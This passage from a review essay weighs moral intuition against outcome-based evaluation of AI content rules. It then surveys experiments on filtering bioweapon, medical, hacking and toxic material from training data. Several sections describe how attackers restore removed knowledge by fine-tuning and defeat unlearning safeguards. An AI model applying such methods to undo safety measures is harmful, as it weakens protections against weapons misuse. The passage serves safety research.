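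People also consider consequences. In *Bans vs. Warning Labels*, Jhaver (2023) found that users chose between banning an online community and putting a warning on it partly based on which they thought would work. Good Authority's *What we learned about free speech in 2025* describes a study in which people were willing to censor statements they believed to be both false and harmful.

### Values that people refuse to trade

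In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) studied values that people won't trade for anything else, especially money. They proposed that such values come from rules about actions, so people care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. If so, people who hold such a value should tend to think a small violation is as bad as a large one, which psychologists call quantity insensitivity. They should also feel a special duty not to take part in the wrong themselves, get angry when someone proposes a trade-off, and persuade themselves that no trade-off is necessary. In the paper's five experiments, each of these tendencies was correlated with refusing to make trade-offs.

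*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) gives the example of people who wouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase made no difference to any forest. Some people might similarly want an AI company to remove hacking material from its training data even if every attacker could use a rival's model. The company would avoid contributing to attacks itself, but judged by results, this matters only if it changes what attackers do.

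Baron and Leshner also found that protected values are less absolute than they sound. In one experiment, people said whether various acts, such as causing the extinction of a fish species, were unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits". The researchers then asked some of them to imagine a benefit that would justify half of the acts. Absolute refusals fell from 48% to 34% for those acts, but stayed at about 46% for the acts that the researchers hadn't challenged. In other experiments, people were less absolute when a violation was small or unlikely.

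Even quantity insensitivity may depend on how the question is asked. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin gave 74 undergraduates three dilemmas. In one, opening a dam would save 20 species of fish but wipe out some others downstream. Half of the students had to state the largest loss at which they would still act. Those with protected values accepted smaller losses than the rest, as earlier research had found, even though refusing to open the dam would kill more fish. The other half said yes or no to a series of specific losses, and in this group students with protected values instead accepted larger losses to save more. The researchers think that the first format draws attention to whether to act at all, and the second to the balance of gains and losses.

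A poll on AI rules could easily have the same problem. People are likely to say no outright if asked, "Should a company be allowed to generate illegal images in a laboratory?" The same people might answer differently if the question described how many illegal images the test might prevent.

### In defence of intuition

An outcome-based evaluation counts only the harms that evaluators chose to measure. If Feldman is right that people own their images, a fake nude wrongs its subject even when they never find out, and a survey of victims would miss that wrong. People often notice violations of rights and dignity before anyone knows how to measure them. Some harms, such as a gradual change in how people regard children or a minority, may never show up in data.

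MacCoun quotes the legal scholar Dan Kahan, who argues that disgust is sometimes indispensable for seeing what is at stake in a law. MacCoun also gives a historical reason for academics not to look down on simple moral reactions. Before the American Civil War, abolitionists used significantly simpler arguments than slavery's defenders did.

Intuition also offers some protection against self-serving calculations. Baron and Leshner describe an argument utilitarian philosophers have made since Mill, that people should sometimes follow a rule without exceptions because they are bad at recognising the real exceptions. In their example, most political terrorists believe they serve the greater good, but in hindsight essentially none have been right. An AI company that profits from looser rules has a reason to find exceptions, and it can usually hire people to write the analysis. Firm values may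 also make people harder to manipulate. Tanner and Medin (2004), in a paper also titled *Protected Values*, found that people with strong protected values made the same environmental choices whether the researchers described the outcomes positively or negatively, while the description swayed people with few such values.

These are good reasons to take intuitions seriously, though people who rely on disgust have often mistaken the unfamiliar for the wrong. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whom MacCoun also quotes, argues that disgust is "rooted in magical thinking" and leads people to confuse the act with the person who does it. She considers anger and fear more reliable guides for law.

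Social pressure may also distort moral judgements. Geiser, Silver and Small ran seven experiments with 6,075 American adults for *Reluctance to Downplay*. People readily condemned a worse act more strongly after judging a milder one, but when they judged the worse act first, they often condemned both equally, apparently because calling something "less bad" can look like excusing it. Someone who has just discussed photographs of child abuse may therefore hesitate to call an invented image less serious, even if they think it is.

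People seem to give more weight to results when they compare options side by side. Bartels (2008) found that when people judged a harmful decision by itself, their approval depended partly on the moral rules they endorsed. When they judged both options together, total harm influenced them, but whether the harm was done or allowed did not. People can also reason about an intuition without giving it up. In *Harm Reduction and Moral Desert in the Context of Drug Policy*, Porter (2020) accepts for the sake of argument that people should get what they deserve, but maintains that drug users don't deserve injuries that society could easily prevent.

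A sensible compromise is to use intuition to help decide which harms to count and which methods are off limits, and evidence to estimate the size of a rule's effects. For example, disgust at a picture may be good evidence that making it is wrong, but it doesn't help predict how many people will switch to another tool if it is banned.

### What an outcome-based evaluation counts

MacCoun defines total harm as average harm × prevalence × quantity, added up across types of harm. Prevalence is the number of people who do something, and quantity is how much each of them does. A rule can lower one of these and raise another. If a ban halves the number of people making fake nudes but the rest move to a tool whose pictures do three times the damage, total harm rises by half.

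Judging a rule by its results means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rule, not with what happened before it. Image generators get better and cheaper every year, so abuse might rise after a ban and still be lower than it would have been without one. It might also fall for an unrelated reason.

| Effect of the rule | What to estimate | Who mainly gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
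| Misuse prevented | How many people fail who would have succeeded | Their likely victims |
| Displacement | How many move elsewhere, how many succeed there, and how severe the results are | Victims of the other tool, who may be different people |
| Testing | Which flaws developers would have found and fixed | Anyone harmed through a flaw that nobody found |
| Lost benefits | Which harmless requests fail and which abilities get worse | Researchers, writers, patients and other lawful users |
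| Compliance | What the rule costs to follow and enforce | Developers, especially small ones, and taxpayers |

Adding all this into one total can hide an injustice. A rule might protect adults whose pictures a mainstream service used to accept, but expose more children to people using an unrestricted service. Even if the total fell, a legislator would need to know whom the rule had left worse off.

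### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people want to misuse an AI tool in a particular way, and 400 of them succeed when there is no rule against it. A new rule makes the tool harder to misuse, and only 100 still succeed with that tool. A company that looks only at its own tool will report a 75% drop in successful misuse.

The rule newly blocks 300 people. Half give up, and the other 150 move to an unrestricted tool, where 60% succeed. That adds 90 successes, for a total of 190, so the rule actually cuts successes by 52.5%.

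Now suppose the same rule also makes it illegal to test the tool for this kind of misuse. The developer misses several weaknesses, and 250 people succeed on the restricted tool instead of 100. The rule blocks 150 people, of whom 75 move elsewhere, and 45 of those succeed. In total, 295 people succeed, a cut of 26%.

| | Succeed on the original tool | Succeed elsewhere | Total | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
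| No rule | 400 | 0 | 400 | – |
| Rule, nobody moves | 100 | 0 | 100 | 75% |
| Rule, half of those blocked move | 100 | 90 | 190 | 52.5% |
| As above, and testing stops | 250 | 45 | 295 | 26% |

So far the example treats every success as equally harmful. Successes with the unrestricted tool might do more harm, for example because it accepts photographs of children or keeps no records that the police could use. If each one does *h* times as much harm, total harm with the rule and testing is 100 + 90*h*, compared with 400 without the rule. The rule increases total harm only if *h* is more than about 3.3.

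That threshold is 1 divided by the proportion of blocked people who succeed elsewhere. Here that proportion is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, so the threshold is about 3.3. It doesn't depend on how many people the rule blocks, so it is the same when testing stops, but it depends heavily on how many of them move. If 90% move, the rule backfires once *h* passes about 1.9. If 10% move, *h* has to exceed about 16.7. Someone who wants a particular answer can probably get it by choosing the right guess, which is what defenders of intuition worry about. Publishing the threshold along with the guess at least lets readers see how much the answer depends on the guess.

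Harm to lawful users can also change the verdict. Suppose the rule also makes the tool refuse 21,000 people with harmless requests. With testing, the rule prevents 210 successes, or one for every 100 people it wrongly refuses. If all successes are equally harmful, the rule does more harm than good when the average wrongful refusal does more than a hundredth as much harm as one success. The rule would clearly be worth having if a success meant a biological weapon, but if it meant a rude joke, the refusals could easily do more harm.

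The example also assumes that the rule doesn't change how many people want to misuse the tool, and that the 600 who would have failed anyway don't try another tool. A real rule might deter some people, or others might learn from publicity about it that the unrestricted tool exists.

### Designs that could identify an effect

Displacement is hard to measure because it happens outside the tool that the rule covers. One approach is a before-and-after comparison with a control group. Suppose, again with invented figures, that after a state bans "nudify" apps the number of victims falls from 50 to 40 per 100,000 people, while in a similar state without a ban it falls from 50 to 46. The ban's estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, 10 minus 4, or 6 fewer victims per 100,000. This estimate is valid only if the two states would have followed the same trend without the ban. That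 is doubtful if the first state passed its law because cases had risen sharply, since cases might have fallen back anyway.

Researchers can make a stronger comparison when states adopt the same ban in different years. If ten states do so, researchers can compare each one with states that haven't adopted the ban yet. An unrelated event might coincide with one state's ban, but it is unlikely to coincide with all ten. Researchers have to be careful when comparing late adopters with early ones, because the early bans may still be taking effect.

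AI services cross borders, which can bias the results in either direction. A developer may apply the strictest state's rule everywhere, so the control states are also under the rule and the ban seems to do nothing. Blocked users may also target people in the control states, which makes the ban look better than it is. Counts of reports may go up just because companies search harder. A repeated survey that asks a random sample of people whether anyone has made fake sexual pictures of them would be less sensitive to this, though it would miss victims who don't know the pictures exist.

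Researchers can test training-data filters experimentally by randomly choosing which topics to filter, training several models with and without that material, and comparing them. Training several of each shows how much the results vary by chance. *Deep Ignorance* compared filtered and unfiltered models in roughly this way, though with a deliberately chosen topic. Such experiments can show how a filter affects what a model can do. To find out whether people could do more harm with the model, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a filtered model, an unfiltered one or an ordinary web search, and give them all a harmless task that requires similar skills to a harmful one.

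A company could also turn on a refusal for a random half of its users. It would learn how many rephrase the request and how many stop asking, but not how many leave for another service, which it would need to know to measure displacement. For abuse images, it would also be indefensible to leave the safeguard off for half of the users.

### Deciding without the evidence

Legislators and developers usually have to decide before anyone has done such a study, and for very rare disasters no study will ever be large enough. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an event hasn't happened in *n* years, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n* a year. Ten years without an AI-assisted biological attack would be compatible with a rate of nearly one every three years, so we would learn very little from it about whether anybody's filter was working.

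People often respond by assigning a burden of proof, either to those who want to restrict speech or knowledge, who must first show that it does harm, or to developers, who must show that a product is safe before releasing it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues take something like the second position when they demand extraordinary evidence that synthetic abuse material is harmless. Where evidence is scarce, whoever has the burden will usually lose, so assigning it can decide the dispute. The assignment therefore needs a justification, and the best one available is how bad it would be to restrict something harmless compared with allowing something harmful.

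Let *H* be the harm a rule would prevent if it worked, *C* the value of the useful speech, knowledge and testing it would block, and *p* the probability that it works. If the rule either works or has no effect on the harm, it is worth adopting when *pH* is greater than *C*. If *H* is 100 times *C*, even a 5% chance of success is enough, because the expected benefit is five times *C*. This is the usual argument for precaution, and it is a strong one for filtering out weapons knowledge.

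But the argument leaves out the possibility that the rule backfires. If there is a probability *q* that it causes extra harm *B*, the condition becomes *pH* > *C* + *qB*. Suppose the other figures stay the same, and the rule has a 10% chance of backfiring and doing half as much harm as it might have prevented. The right side is then 1 + 5 = 6, which is greater than 5, so the rule is no longer worth adopting. Anyone who supports a rule "just in case" should therefore explain why *qB* is small. For a data filter it may well be, because a model that knows less about nerve agents is unlikely to create many new poisoners. It is harder to be confident that *qB* is small for a ban that also stops developers from testing for what it prohibits.

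A developer can publish withheld weights next year but can't recall published ones, which is a reason to wait if better evidence is likely to arrive soon. Waiting keeps both options open, and that has value even when immediate release looks slightly better on current estimates. The same reasoning applies to a fake nude of a real person, which may circulate for the rest of that person's life.

Restrictions can also have permanent effects. A patient who dies while a useful model is on hold doesn't benefit from its later release, and users who get used to an unrestricted tool may not return to a mainstream one when it loosens its policy. Laws against things people find disgusting are also hard to repeal, because a politician who proposes repeal will seem to be defending those things. A legislature can reduce that risk by giving a ban an expiry date and requiring an evaluation before renewal.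 This works only if someone starts collecting data before the ban takes effect, because nobody can go back and measure what things were like without it.

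## Removing dangerous knowledge from training text

Training-data filters are among the easier restrictions to test, because a laboratory can train the same model twice, with and without text on a subject. Several teams have done this with biology, medicine and weapons knowledge. In most of these experiments, filtering clearly reduced the model's knowledge of the subject. The teams differ a good deal on how quickly someone can restore that knowledge with further training, and they say less about what specialists lose when it is removed.

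### Filtering biology out of a mid-sized model

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments, *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). They used unfiltered text for one model and filtered text for the others. They repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model had the same amount of training.

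They filtered the text with the word list and classifier described earlier. This took little compute because the slower classifier only ran on documents that the word list had flagged. The whole job took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous subjects. One is about which viral vector is good at carrying genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist would also want to know.

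The researchers found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the test, compared with 25% for random guessing. To try to fix this, they made two harder versions. The first leaves out the questions that three other language models had guessed correctly from the options alone. The second shows the model each answer separately and compares how probable the model finds them.

On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but "circuit breaking" lowered scores further. Circuit breaking is an unlearning method that retrains a finished model so that dangerous subjects scramble its internal activity. Judged only by models' answers to questions, filtering was about as good as the best existing alternative.

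Filtering did much better once the researchers started altering the models. Acting as an attacker who had downloaded a model and wanted to restore the filtered biology knowledge, they trained it further on scientific papers of the kind the filter was meant to remove. This training ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors that a hobbyist could rent. The filtered models resisted throughout, while earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers put the filtered models' advantage over post-training methods at more than tenfold.

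People can also break a safeguard by accident. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. This is good evidence that filtering had kept the knowledge out, while circuit breaking had only suppressed knowledge the models still had.

The researchers measured how far information in the prompt could make up for the filter. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model impaired its ability to use the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of methods stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the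 abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the right paper could simply read it. That is fair if the person does the searching, but less reassuring if an AI agent does, because much of what an expert contributes is picking the useful papers out of thousands and explaining them.

They also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping this would make the truth even harder to restore. It didn't help much, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them exploit quirks of the test. If so, a model can gain points on these questions without learning any true facts, which is a reason to interpret small changes in score carefully.

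### What a 33% cut means

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a medium-sized model. They reported that this cut its performance on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, but its accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, or 2.9 percentage points.

Both figures are correct. The questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing would get 25% right by guessing. The researchers counted only the margin above that:

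(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept about 67% of the margin and lost about 33%. Without subtracting chance, the relative fall is under 9%.

Subtracting chance is sensible. Suppose a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this formula, *k* was 11.6% for the unfiltered model and 7.7% for the filtered one, a drop of a third.

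The same calculation shows that the unfiltered model knew little to begin with. On the biology questions, always picking the longest answer would probably have scored higher than either model. A 33% cut in so little knowledge doesn't establish that the same filter would remove a third of what a leading model knows. The researchers give an error of ±0.4 points on each score, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. But if those are standard errors, the 33% figure is uncertain by five or six percentage points either way, and it comes from one of several filter settings they tried.

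At that setting, the filter did not significantly reduce performance in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology. An overly aggressive filter mainly reduced performance in chemistry and biology.

The researchers' most useful finding for other developers may be that one of their filters failed to reduce the model's weapons knowledge. They compared six ways of spotting dangerous documents, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on labelled test documents. Running it on the whole corpus was too expensive, so they used a small fine-tuned classifier and tried adding Claude as a second step. With this two-step filter, the model's weapons-knowledge score rose slightly. Language models had written the test documents, and real web pages are probably harder to judge. A developer who checks only how well a filter sorts test documents could easily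 choose one that doesn't work.

Casper and colleagues cite evidence that one version of filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the method matter a great deal and, like Biderman, complain that developers publish too few of those details.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

Both teams removed whole documents. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that this is too crude, because models can learn a subject from fragments. They cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that learned basic French from French phrases in some of its English training documents.

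A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page. One of Rathi and Radford's sample pages is about growing vegetables in water and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. If the filter keeps the page, the model learns a little about disease, but if it discards the page, the model misses the gardening information. A token filter can remove the few words about disease and leave the rest.

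Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and biology as a neighbouring subject worth keeping. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the model could read medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, they replaced those tokens with a blank marker, so the model never saw them.

They then varied the strictness of both kinds of filter, removing between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For any given loss of medical ability, the token filter reduced ability in biology less than the other filter did.

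The difference grew with the size of the model. Rathi and Radford express it as a "compute slowdown", which is how many times less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, this was about 30 times with document filtering and over 7,000 times with token removal. They increased training text in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal was about as good on medicine as an unfiltered one with just over 20 million parameters. That is smaller than any model they trained, so the exact figure depends on extending a trend, but the gap between 30 and 7,000 is large enough that this probably doesn't matter.

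The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and gave very poor answers to ordinary health questions. One answer was that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria", and another was that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease.

The models with medical tokens removed were also easier to train to refuse medical questions. "Learn, then align" would predict the opposite, since a model that has never seen medicine might not know when to decline one. After refusal training, the token-filtered models refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered other questions normally. The document-filtered model refused harmless requests nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models were learning to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than recognising toxicity. But these models were poor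 at telling one medical speciality from another, so a developer who wanted refusals on infectious disease but not on neurology might struggle.

### Two answers on how long a filter lasts

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) suggests that filtering is much less durable than it has looked so far. Glarou and Jaggi also used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and removed the most medical documents, which made up a fifth of the corpus. They then trained their filtered models on articles from PubMed, a large medical database, and counted how many tokens the models needed to match the unfiltered model at predicting such articles.

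The figure for their largest model, which has about a billion parameters, was 100,000 tokens, or perhaps 75,000 words, the length of a novel.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Subject removed | Dual-use biology | Medicine |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | About 1 billion parameters |
| Original training | 550 billion tokens | About 20 billion tokens |
| Measure of recovery | Answers to factual questions | Prediction of medical articles |
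| Further training | Filtered models resisted up to 305 million tokens | Filtered model caught up after 0.10 million tokens |

The two results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because Glarou and Jaggi measured loss. Loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. But most of a medical article consists of ordinary words and stock phrases, which a model can get better at predicting without learning any medicine.

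A test based on average loss can't distinguish learning medical facts from getting better at predicting routine text. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens, of which 95 are routine and five state medical facts. If further training lowers the loss by 0.1 on each routine token, the average falls by 0.095. To get the same improvement from the facts alone, which is much harder, the loss on each of the five tokens would have to fall by 1.9, making the right token nearly seven times as probable. Asking about a specific fact can show whether the model has learned it, at least if the model isn't guessing.

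The target was also fairly easy to reach. The filtered model was trained on PubMed articles and then had to match the unfiltered model at predicting PubMed articles. The unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages, with no extra training on PubMed.

*DETER* provides some evidence that the choice of measure matters. Glarou and Jaggi compared token filtering with their own new method, described below. On medical articles, their method took about nine times as much further training to undo as token filtering did, but on medical exam questions the two were level by the end of a longer attack.

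Rathi and Radford also measured loss on medical text, and found that document filtering had only a modest advantage over unlearning. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring a document-filtered model took about 1.5 times as much text as restoring one treated with a standard unlearning method, while restoring a model trained with token removal took 13 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues tested models with factual questions and found a much larger advantage for document filtering.

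The subject being filtered may also matter. Medicine is a broad field that overlaps with a lot of everyday writing, so traces of it will survive almost any filter and give later training something to build on. The facts in WMDP-Bio are rarer and more specific. This difference would fit the view of Casper and colleagues that the effects of filtering last when it removes a whole technical field, although Casper and colleagues add that filtering niche scientific topics hasn't produced durable safeguards.

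The effect of scale is harder to assess. O'Brien's models were bigger and had seen far more text, which might make them take more text to change. But even as a share of the original training, the attack on them was about 100 times as long as the one that restored Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model. In *DETER*, the amount of text needed to undo filtering didn't rise with model size. The smallest model needed 0.13 million tokens, and the largest, with nine times as many parameters, needed 0.10 million. Rathi and Radford similarly found that larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training. A large filtered model may therefore start further behind an unfiltered one and still relearn the removed material quickly.

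No single experiment has separated these explanations, but O'Brien and colleagues published their models, so somebody could run the PubMed test on them. Until then, *Deep Ignorance* is the better evidence about whether specific facts come back, and *DETER* about how fast a model can readapt to a field. An attacker needs both the facts and a model adapted to the field, along with practical skills that neither test measures. Calling filtered models "tamper-resistant" is reasonable as a comparison with other safeguards, but a determined group with a good library might still be able to retrain one.

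Glarou and Jaggi's own method adds a second safeguard to the filter. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make the next token more probable. Once every 50 steps, they instead adjusted the weights to make text from some of the removed medical documents less probable. At a billion parameters, this raised the amount of text needed to undo the protection from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as much. The increase was only threefold in their smallest model, so the advantage may grow further with size. They acknowledge that 2.09 million tokens is still a small amount of text, and every method they tried eventually failed.

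### What specialists lose

Filtering seems to leave a model's general ability intact, as most reports of it say. A model trained on less text about viruses can still write code and discuss Roman law. But tests of general ability are a poor guide to the most important losses, because biologists are the users a biology filter is most likely to hurt.

O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent damage to common sense, reading or general knowledge. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a standard exam covering 57 subjects, but left out its four biology-related ones. They tested high-school and college biology separately, and excluded virology and medical genetics altogether because those questions overlapped so much with the knowledge they were trying to remove. This makes sense as a check for accidental damage, but the tests of useful ability therefore omitted the two subjects where a vaccine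 researcher would notice the filter most.

*DETER* shows that filtering can also worsen a model's performance on neighbouring subjects. In the largest filtered model, loss on the right answers rose by 1.27 for medical questions and by 0.44 for biology questions, which Glarou and Jaggi wanted the model to answer well. It rose by only 0.03 for general questions, so an average over many subjects would have hidden almost all of the damage in biology.

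A stricter filter would generally remove more harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents loses less harmless text for the same reduction in dangerous knowledge, but it can't avoid the loss when the same sentence is useful to both a gene therapist and a poisoner, because no classifier can separate the two uses.

Easy retraining also helps legitimate users. If a novel's worth of articles is enough to teach a filtered model medicine, a hospital can do that in an afternoon, and the filter barely hinders it. If the filter's effect survives training on hundreds of millions of tokens, the hospital has the same difficulty as an attacker. A developer can't make a filter harder to undo only for people with bad intentions, because a model's weights don't depend on who is training them. The most a developer can do is choose a subject for which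 good training material is harder for attackers to find than for researchers.

For very dangerous knowledge, this trade-off may still be well worth it. Removing even a small chance of a pandemic would justify giving virologists a somewhat worse assistant, and they have other tools. The case for filtering is much weaker for a subject like medicine, which these experiments use only as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Millions of people ask chatbots about their health, and a model that describes bone cysts as bacteria could hurt some of them.

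### Putting the knowledge where a developer can cut it out

With filtering, a developer must decide before pretraining which knowledge no user will get from the model. Knowledge localisation is meant to postpone that decision. The model still learns the dangerous subject, but training directs that knowledge into a chosen part of the network, which the developer can later delete.

Rathi and Radford mention "gradient routing", a way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Training on an ordinary document can adjust most of the model's weights, while training on one labelled as dangerous adjusts only a reserved block. The developer deletes that block after training, which ideally removes the dangerous knowledge too.

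In principle, gradient routing handles labelling mistakes better than filtering does. If a filter misses a virology paper, the model learns from it as it would from any other text. With gradient routing, the reserved block already specialises in virology by the time the model trains on an unlabelled paper, so much of what the model learns from that paper may still end up in the block.

In modular pretraining, a developer trains a shared core on general text and separate modules on particular subjects. It could then release the core publicly and offer a virology module only to vetted laboratories. With filtering, the developer would need two full pretraining runs to produce a restricted model and an unrestricted one.

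Neither approach removes the basic difficulties. Virology builds on ordinary cell biology, so some dangerous knowledge is likely to end up in the core, or some useful knowledge to be removed with the module. An attacker can still retrain the core or put papers in its prompt. Unlike filtering, these approaches also leave the company with a file containing exactly the knowledge it was worried about, which it has to protect from theft.

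Another alternative is to suppress the dangerous knowledge in a finished model, then train a new model to imitate it, in the hope that only the visible behaviour carries over. Rathi and Radford say that the result can match a model trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the researchers who tried this used models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps, so it's too early to say whether it would withstand the attacks used in *Deep Ignorance*.

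### Hacking and general coding skill

Virology facts are mostly found in texts about virology. But much of what an attacker needs to break into software is also in texts about writing and repairing software, so a filter probably couldn't remove the knowledge needed for attacks without also removing knowledge needed for programming.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best public example of removing dangerous material from training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as it received more post-training. Moonshot traced this to security material scattered through the general data it used between pretraining and post-training, and to a set of security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. The company removed both and kept the ordinary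 coding tasks.

It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It succeeded if it could make the target run arbitrary code within three attempts.

According to the scores Constantin reported, the new model without the cuts scored 90.5%, 57.2 points above K3's 33.3%. With the cuts, it still gained 47.7 points, or 83% as much, so most of the improvement came from something other than the material Moonshot removed. The cuts did double the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. That might matter a little to an attacker with one particular target, but an attacker with many targets, or the patience to try more than three times, would hardly notice.

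The result fits three explanations. The first is that hacking ability may simply grow out of coding ability. An exploit writer has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does in unusual conditions, and keep adjusting a program until it works, and a model practises all of this when it fixes ordinary bugs. The second is that Moonshot may have missed some of the security material. The third is that more practice at coding may have taught K3.1 Pro to use security knowledge it already had. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so it started with everything K3 had learned in pretraining, including whatever K3 had read about security.

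So this didn't test filtering a pretraining corpus. To find out how much hacking ability comes from coding alone, a company would have to remove security material before pretraining, then give the model the same coding practice. It would also need to compare how well models trained with and without that material find and repair flaws, because defenders read it too. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open problem for filtering.

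It is also unclear why K3 was so weak at hacking to begin with. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by British and American government testers, reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. K3 did so in a third of Moonshot's tasks, so Moonshot's test is probably easier, and an 81% score on it doesn't imply a score near 81% on ExploitBench.

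The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation for the weakness. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with hacking, so those outputs would contain few examples of such help. If that is what happened, Anthropic's restriction on outputs in effect filtered Moonshot's training data.

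Nobody has tested this hypothesis. It depends on an accusation about where K3's training data came from, and the government testers didn't suggest any cause for the weakness. K3 was also well behind the leading models in mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), and Anthropic has no reason to block mathematics. A better test would check whether K3 is unusually weak in other subjects that Anthropic blocks, such as weapons biology, and about as good as its rivals in neighbouring subjects that Anthropic allows. Whatever the cause, the weakness didn't last. K3.1 Pro came out three months after K3 and solved more than twice as many of Moonshot's hacking tasks, even though Moonshot had removed the security material from its later training.

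## Removing toxic text and stories of misbehaving AI

Developers filter out biology text so that a model knows less biology, but they filter out racist abuse so that it behaves better, and it may need to know quite a lot about abuse to do that. A similar question has come up about the many stories on the web in which AI systems lie or seize power. Some researchers suspect that these stories teach models to do the same.

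### An early warning about toxicity filters

In an early large test, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. At the time, developers rarely explained why they had chosen a filter or what effect it had. The team found toxic documents with Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be toxic. Toxic text includes insults, obscenity and threats.

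Stricter filters produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising it and at answering questions, including questions unrelated to toxicity. The mildest filter kept 98% of the text and made almost no difference. The strictest kept 61% and lowered average question-answering performance by 2.7%. Removing the *least* toxic 8% of documents instead raised the average by 1.7%. A reversed filter of this kind also gave the best toxicity detection on every dataset tested.

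Longpre and colleagues warn that the filtered models may have done worse on questions only because they had less text to learn from. Their other results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. A "quality" filter, which keeps text resembling sources such as Wikipedia and books, kept 73% of the corpus and still raised the average score by 1.2%. A toxicity filter that kept 76% lowered it by 2.0%.

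Removing toxic text can hurt a model partly because that text is often well written. In the corpora one study examined, books contained unusually large amounts of profanity and sexual content but also scored high for quality. Leaving books out of training made a model's output less toxic but also made the model worse at answering questions and detecting toxicity.

Perspective also graded the models' output, so some of the improvement may only reflect models learning to avoid text that Perspective flags. It wrongly flags some harmless text, which matters a lot to groups whose ordinary speech a classifier labels as abuse. The study also didn't test the effect of adding safety training after pretraining, which nearly all developers now do.

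### Adding 4chan on purpose

Li and colleagues tested whether training a model on more toxic text makes it easier to detoxify afterwards. They started with about 20 billion tokens of C4, which is fairly clean web text, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content, in steps of five percentage points up to 25% of the mix. They kept the amount of clean text the same, so no model could do worse for lack of it. They trained each version twice from different random starting points.

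Including a moderate share of 4chan text in the training data slightly improved the models' general knowledge, and toxicity detection kept improving as the share rose. To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers that try to predict from a model's internal activity whether the text it is reading is toxic. They fitted one to each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained on the most 4chan text than in the one trained on clean data, but more heads reached very high accuracy. Those heads matter because the researchers steered the models by adjusting only 30 heads, and steering works best on heads that represent toxicity clearly.

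The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Toxicity scores range from 0 to 100 and are based on the models' responses to ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups. A larger rise in loss on ordinary text means the steering did more general damage to the model.

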